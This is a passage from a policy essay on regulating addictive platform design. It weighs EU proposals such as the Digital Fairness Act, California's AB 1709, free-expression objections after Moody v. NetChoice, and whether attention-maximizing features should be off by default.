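| Infinite scroll | Banned, according to press reports | Banned without meaningful breaks | Allowed with an off switch |
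| Clip chosen because this user may leave | Banned as part of a personalized feed | Banned if likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Not among the named examples |

For adults, the clip would mostly fall under the general bans on manipulation and unfairness, which are the hardest of these rules to apply. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. In cases affecting much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

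### Three objections to regulating addictive design

Critics object that these laws regulate an addiction that is not a formal diagnosis. In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) argues that the DSA is based on the assumption that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll trigger compulsive use almost like a stimulus in a laboratory, and that it neglects personal, social and structural causes. Removing autoplay would not address a teenager's loneliness, for example.

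This is a better reason to expect less from design rules than to have none, and Mbioh would combine proportionate rules with measures that address the other causes earlier. The two EU proposals concern compulsive or excessive use, which doesn't require a diagnosis. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the Digital Fairness Act as a whole could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Personal and technical causes also interact. If loneliness makes someone slower to leave, a recommender that learns from when people leave can learn to exploit that loneliness.

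Another objection is that there is no clear line between engaging media and addictive design. Novels and television series used cliffhangers long before feeds existed. The law could draw the line at detecting and responding to a loss of interest, which novels can't do, but that would also describe a comedian who switches to better material when the audience gets restless, and nobody wants to ban that.

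Lawmakers have dealt with the difficulty in two ways. One is to list features, so companies know what to do, but a recommender can achieve the same result by other means. The other is to regulate effects, which covers those other means, but companies can't be sure in advance what is forbidden. Article 9 of the KIDS Act combines a general rule with examples, which seems sensible. The Commission's power to update Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would help keep the list current as new features appear, but it would help less with behavior that differs from user to user and has no name.

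DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief written before the proposal, called for a broader ban on design that serves a company's commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy. Such a ban would come close to distinguishing the two clips, but regulators would need a test of autonomy to apply it. They could use the test that Allcott and colleagues suggest for individual features, which here would ask whether people who had tried the feed with and without its response to exit probability would choose in advance to keep that response.

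In the United States, the most serious objection to these laws is based on free expression. *California bans 'addictive' social media features for under-16s* (Ingham, 2026) reports that technology companies are expected to challenge AB 1709 in court. An earlier version of the bill would have banned young people from social media. In June, the privacy group EPIC (2026) warned that courts would swiftly strike that version down because minors have a constitutional right to use social media, and that the rulings could make other regulation harder. It offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The final law lets under-16s keep their accounts, which weakens the free expression objection.

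Companies can still argue that ranking is a form of speech, like a newspaper's choice of front-page stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A recommender trained to keep users from leaving is close to that case, because it promotes whatever keeps them there, regardless of content. Real feeds usually mix such predictions with rules about content, so courts may have to look at each system separately. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court left most of SB 976 in force in 2025.

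### Who has to use the off switch

Other critics think that the Digital Fairness Act requires too little of companies. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that it leaves users to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design, test and profit from. The Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone. According to its impact assessment, it rejected the idea partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

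How much the law achieves could depend on the default setting. Suppose a feature keeps 40 of every 100 users on an app for 20 unwanted minutes a day, or 800 minutes in total, and does the other 60 no harm. If the feature is on by default and two of the 40 turn it off, the total falls by 5 percent. If it is off by default and half of the 40 turn it on, the total falls by 50 percent, though the other 60 have to change a setting once. Two in 100 is a fair guess, since at one point only 1.8 percent of teenagers used Instagram's break reminders when they had to turn them on themselves.

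The Commission's concern about the consumer experience has some merit, because many adults like autoplay and would be irritated without it. Its concern about business models is less persuasive. If switching the features off by default would seriously disrupt a company's business, either people want the features but won't bother to turn them back on, or the company depends on viewing that people wouldn't have chosen, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

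Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted addictive features to be opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed action, so it can't measure what the public prefers.

Off switches can also discredit the rules that require them. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the switches to cookie banners. Companies made the consent process hard to get through, and people's irritation with it then became an argument against privacy law. Confusing controls for addictive features could provoke a similar backlash, although the ban on deliberately complicated ways of refusing should prevent the worst of them.

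Companies might also use the switch as a defense. If someone complains that a feed manipulated them, the company could reply that they were free to turn the feature off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to rule this out. The current structure gives some support for doing so, because failing to provide the switch would automatically be unfair, but providing one would not necessarily make everything else fair. The defense would be especially weak for the special clip, because a user who had turned off autoplay, scrolling and streaks would still get clips chosen to stop them from leaving.
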